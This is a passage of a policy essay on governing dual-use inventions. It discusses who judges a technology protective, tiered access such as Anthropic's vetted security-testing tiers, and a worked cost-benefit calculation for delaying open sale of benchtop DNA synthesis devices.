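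People will also disagree about which inventions are protective. A vaccine researcher might call the DNA machine protective, because a laboratory that owned one could start work on a new disease without waiting for a delivery. The flaw-finding method is protective when a plant's own engineers use it. The official can avoid part of this argument by deciding who may use each invention and for what. Anthropic did this in October 2026 with three tiers of access to its models for security work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and that the company vets them together with the US government.

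Waiting has a cost that the margin does not include. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023) lists medicines, farm products and advanced fuels among the uses of synthetic DNA. If open sale of the machine would bring $5 billion a year in benefits, and vetted laboratories could provide 60 per cent of that under the licence, three years of extra delay would cost $6 billion. If an outbreak without the device in place would do $1 trillion more damage than one with it, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of such an outbreak by more than 0.6 percentage points. If vetted laboratories could provide 90 per cent of the benefit, the delay would cost $1.5 billion and would need to lower that chance by only 0.15 points.
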